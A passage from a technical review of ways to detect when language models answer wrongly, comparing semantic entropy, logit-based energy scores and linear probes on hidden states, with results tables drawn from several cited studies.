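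| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

Where all samples agreed, semantic entropy is always zero, so it scores 50%. The logits score higher, so they contain some information about confident errors, but on average they still rank more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

The paper also provides a rare estimate of how common such errors are. Ma and colleagues also report average precision, which should equal the share of right answers when a score is the same on every question. If so, 14% to 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model and dataset. This fits their remark that the share of wrong answers approaches half on some datasets, and it is far above the few per cent estimated earlier for questions that a model had shown it could answer.

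The overall level of the logits may be an unreliable sign of familiarity. Log loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not reward any particular level, and a link between level and familiarity would have to arise as a side effect. Ma and colleagues' derivation assumes that the true normalising constant is the same for every token, but training does not enforce this. Mukhoti and colleagues tested a related score, the logarithm of Σ exp(zⱼ), on image classifiers. It hardly improved on entropy, scoring 94.6% against 94.4% on house numbers and 53.9% against 50.7% on ImageNet-O.

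Ma and colleagues also claim that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. If that meant data noise, semantic entropy should be useless on questions with one right answer, which have hardly any. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats data noise in curated question sets as negligible for this reason, though it acknowledges that some ambiguity remains. Yet semantic entropy scores about 70% to 75% on TriviaQA in Ma and colleagues' own results. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample, the seventh decimal place of √2, which is 5 but which GPT-4o mini gave as 6. As with the Swahili word, a model that split its probability between the two digits would have high entropy purely from missing knowledge.

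Ma and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the generation process, so their claim is nearly true by definition and describes the model's sampling, not the data. Their method depends only on the weaker claim that semantic entropy misses some epistemic uncertainty, and the cases where all the sampled answers agree but are wrong establish that.

An energy score would not help in either small example. For a Gaussian prediction, the quantity that corresponds to the energy is (y − m)²/(2σ²), which is zero at the model's prediction for every input. In the houseplant model, the logit for survival is 20 for the drowned plant and 1 for a healthy one, so a score based on logits would rate the prediction for the drowned plant as safer.

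### Probes on a model's internal activations

A language model computes its logits from a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that each layer updates. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers while the language model stays fixed. To predict errors, the researcher collects hidden states from many questions, labels each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state. The probe can run after the model has processed the question and before it generates an answer, so it doesn't require repeated sampling.

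A probe's labels determine what it learns, so a probe meant to detect ignorance may recognise only ambiguity if it is trained on questions labelled ambiguous or clear. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared this approach with training probes on ignorance induced by making a model unlearn material or by switching off parts of it at random. Probes trained on induced ignorance improved on an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 8 for probes trained on ambiguity labels from 1,000 AmbigQA questions. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, whose fixed options leave less room for ambiguity in meaning. Tomov and colleagues' probes did only modestly better than guessing on MAQA*, where ambiguity was unavoidable.

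Probes that predict errors can also pick up cues that have little to do with knowledge. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on 444 programming tasks, using unit test results as labels. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, and hidden states may well encode length, so the study also ran the probe after subtracting the part of each hidden-state value that a linear function of prompt length could explain.

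### Do probes work on new subjects?

A probe is most useful on questions for which nobody has labels, so it has to work on subjects it wasn't trained on. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia, using three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes transferred to several other sets of knowledge questions, where they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

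*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for tasks that differ more. Probes trained on one task failed on markedly different ones, and probes trained separately had little in common. Combining several probes didn't fix this. The two findings are compatible if probes transfer only between similar tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes earlier work that found this pattern, with probes transferring, for example, between different kinds of factual recall.

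Even among factual questions, whether a probe transfers to new datasets depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on each of three datasets, tested it on the other two, and compared its accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on their training datasets and 15.2 on the others. Gemma's probes beat it on their training datasets but fell below it on the others, by about half as much. Qwen's probes beat it only slightly on their training datasets and fell slightly below it on the others. Gemma's results on the training datasets were second only to Llama's, so a good score there does not guarantee that a probe will transfer.

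Long reasoning can make linear probes less accurate. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort scored 0.64 at predicting success, while a small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.76. But the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts.

### Where in a language model can uncertainty be observed?

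*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to observe uncertainty in a model. In order, they are the updates that individual components add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution over the meanings of the answers. Each of the last three can be calculated from the one before, but each step loses information. Adding up the updates hides what each component contributed, softmax and the normalisation before it remove information about magnitude, and grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording.

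If two hidden states produce the same probabilities but one leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, the entropy is the same for both, but a probe on the hidden state might distinguish them.

To measure how much the lost information matters, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness from the meanings of 20 sampled answers and then added the features from earlier stages one at a time. These are the scores for two instruction-tuned models, where 0.5 is guessing:

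| Information available to the probe | Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

The meanings already contain most of the information about correctness, and the later rows add little. On multiple-choice questions, the differences almost vanished. But confident errors matter more here than the averages, and hidden states helped most with those errors. When Liang and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest token probabilities, every probe became less accurate, but the gap between hidden states and probabilities widened on the open-ended questions.

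They also compared the probes with ready-made measures that need no labels. None beat the probe with access to the same stage, although semantic entropy came close. One measure, based on how much hidden states vary across samples, fell to chance on multiple-choice questions because nearly identical answers came from nearly identical hidden states. Much of the advantage of looking inside a model therefore seems to depend on having graded answers to learn from.

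In all these studies, the labels came from outside the model, as listed answers or unit tests. Suppose we train a linear probe on x to predict the size of the straight line's error, using true values of the curve between 0 and 1 as labels. The errors are symmetric around x = 0.5, so the best linear probe is flat and predicts an error of 0.064 at every input, including x = 3, where the error is 6.17. The probe does reveal that the line is wrong, but any three of the same labels would be enough to fit the parabola and remove the error.

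In the two-input example, a probe trained while the thermometers agree has only errors of zero to learn from.
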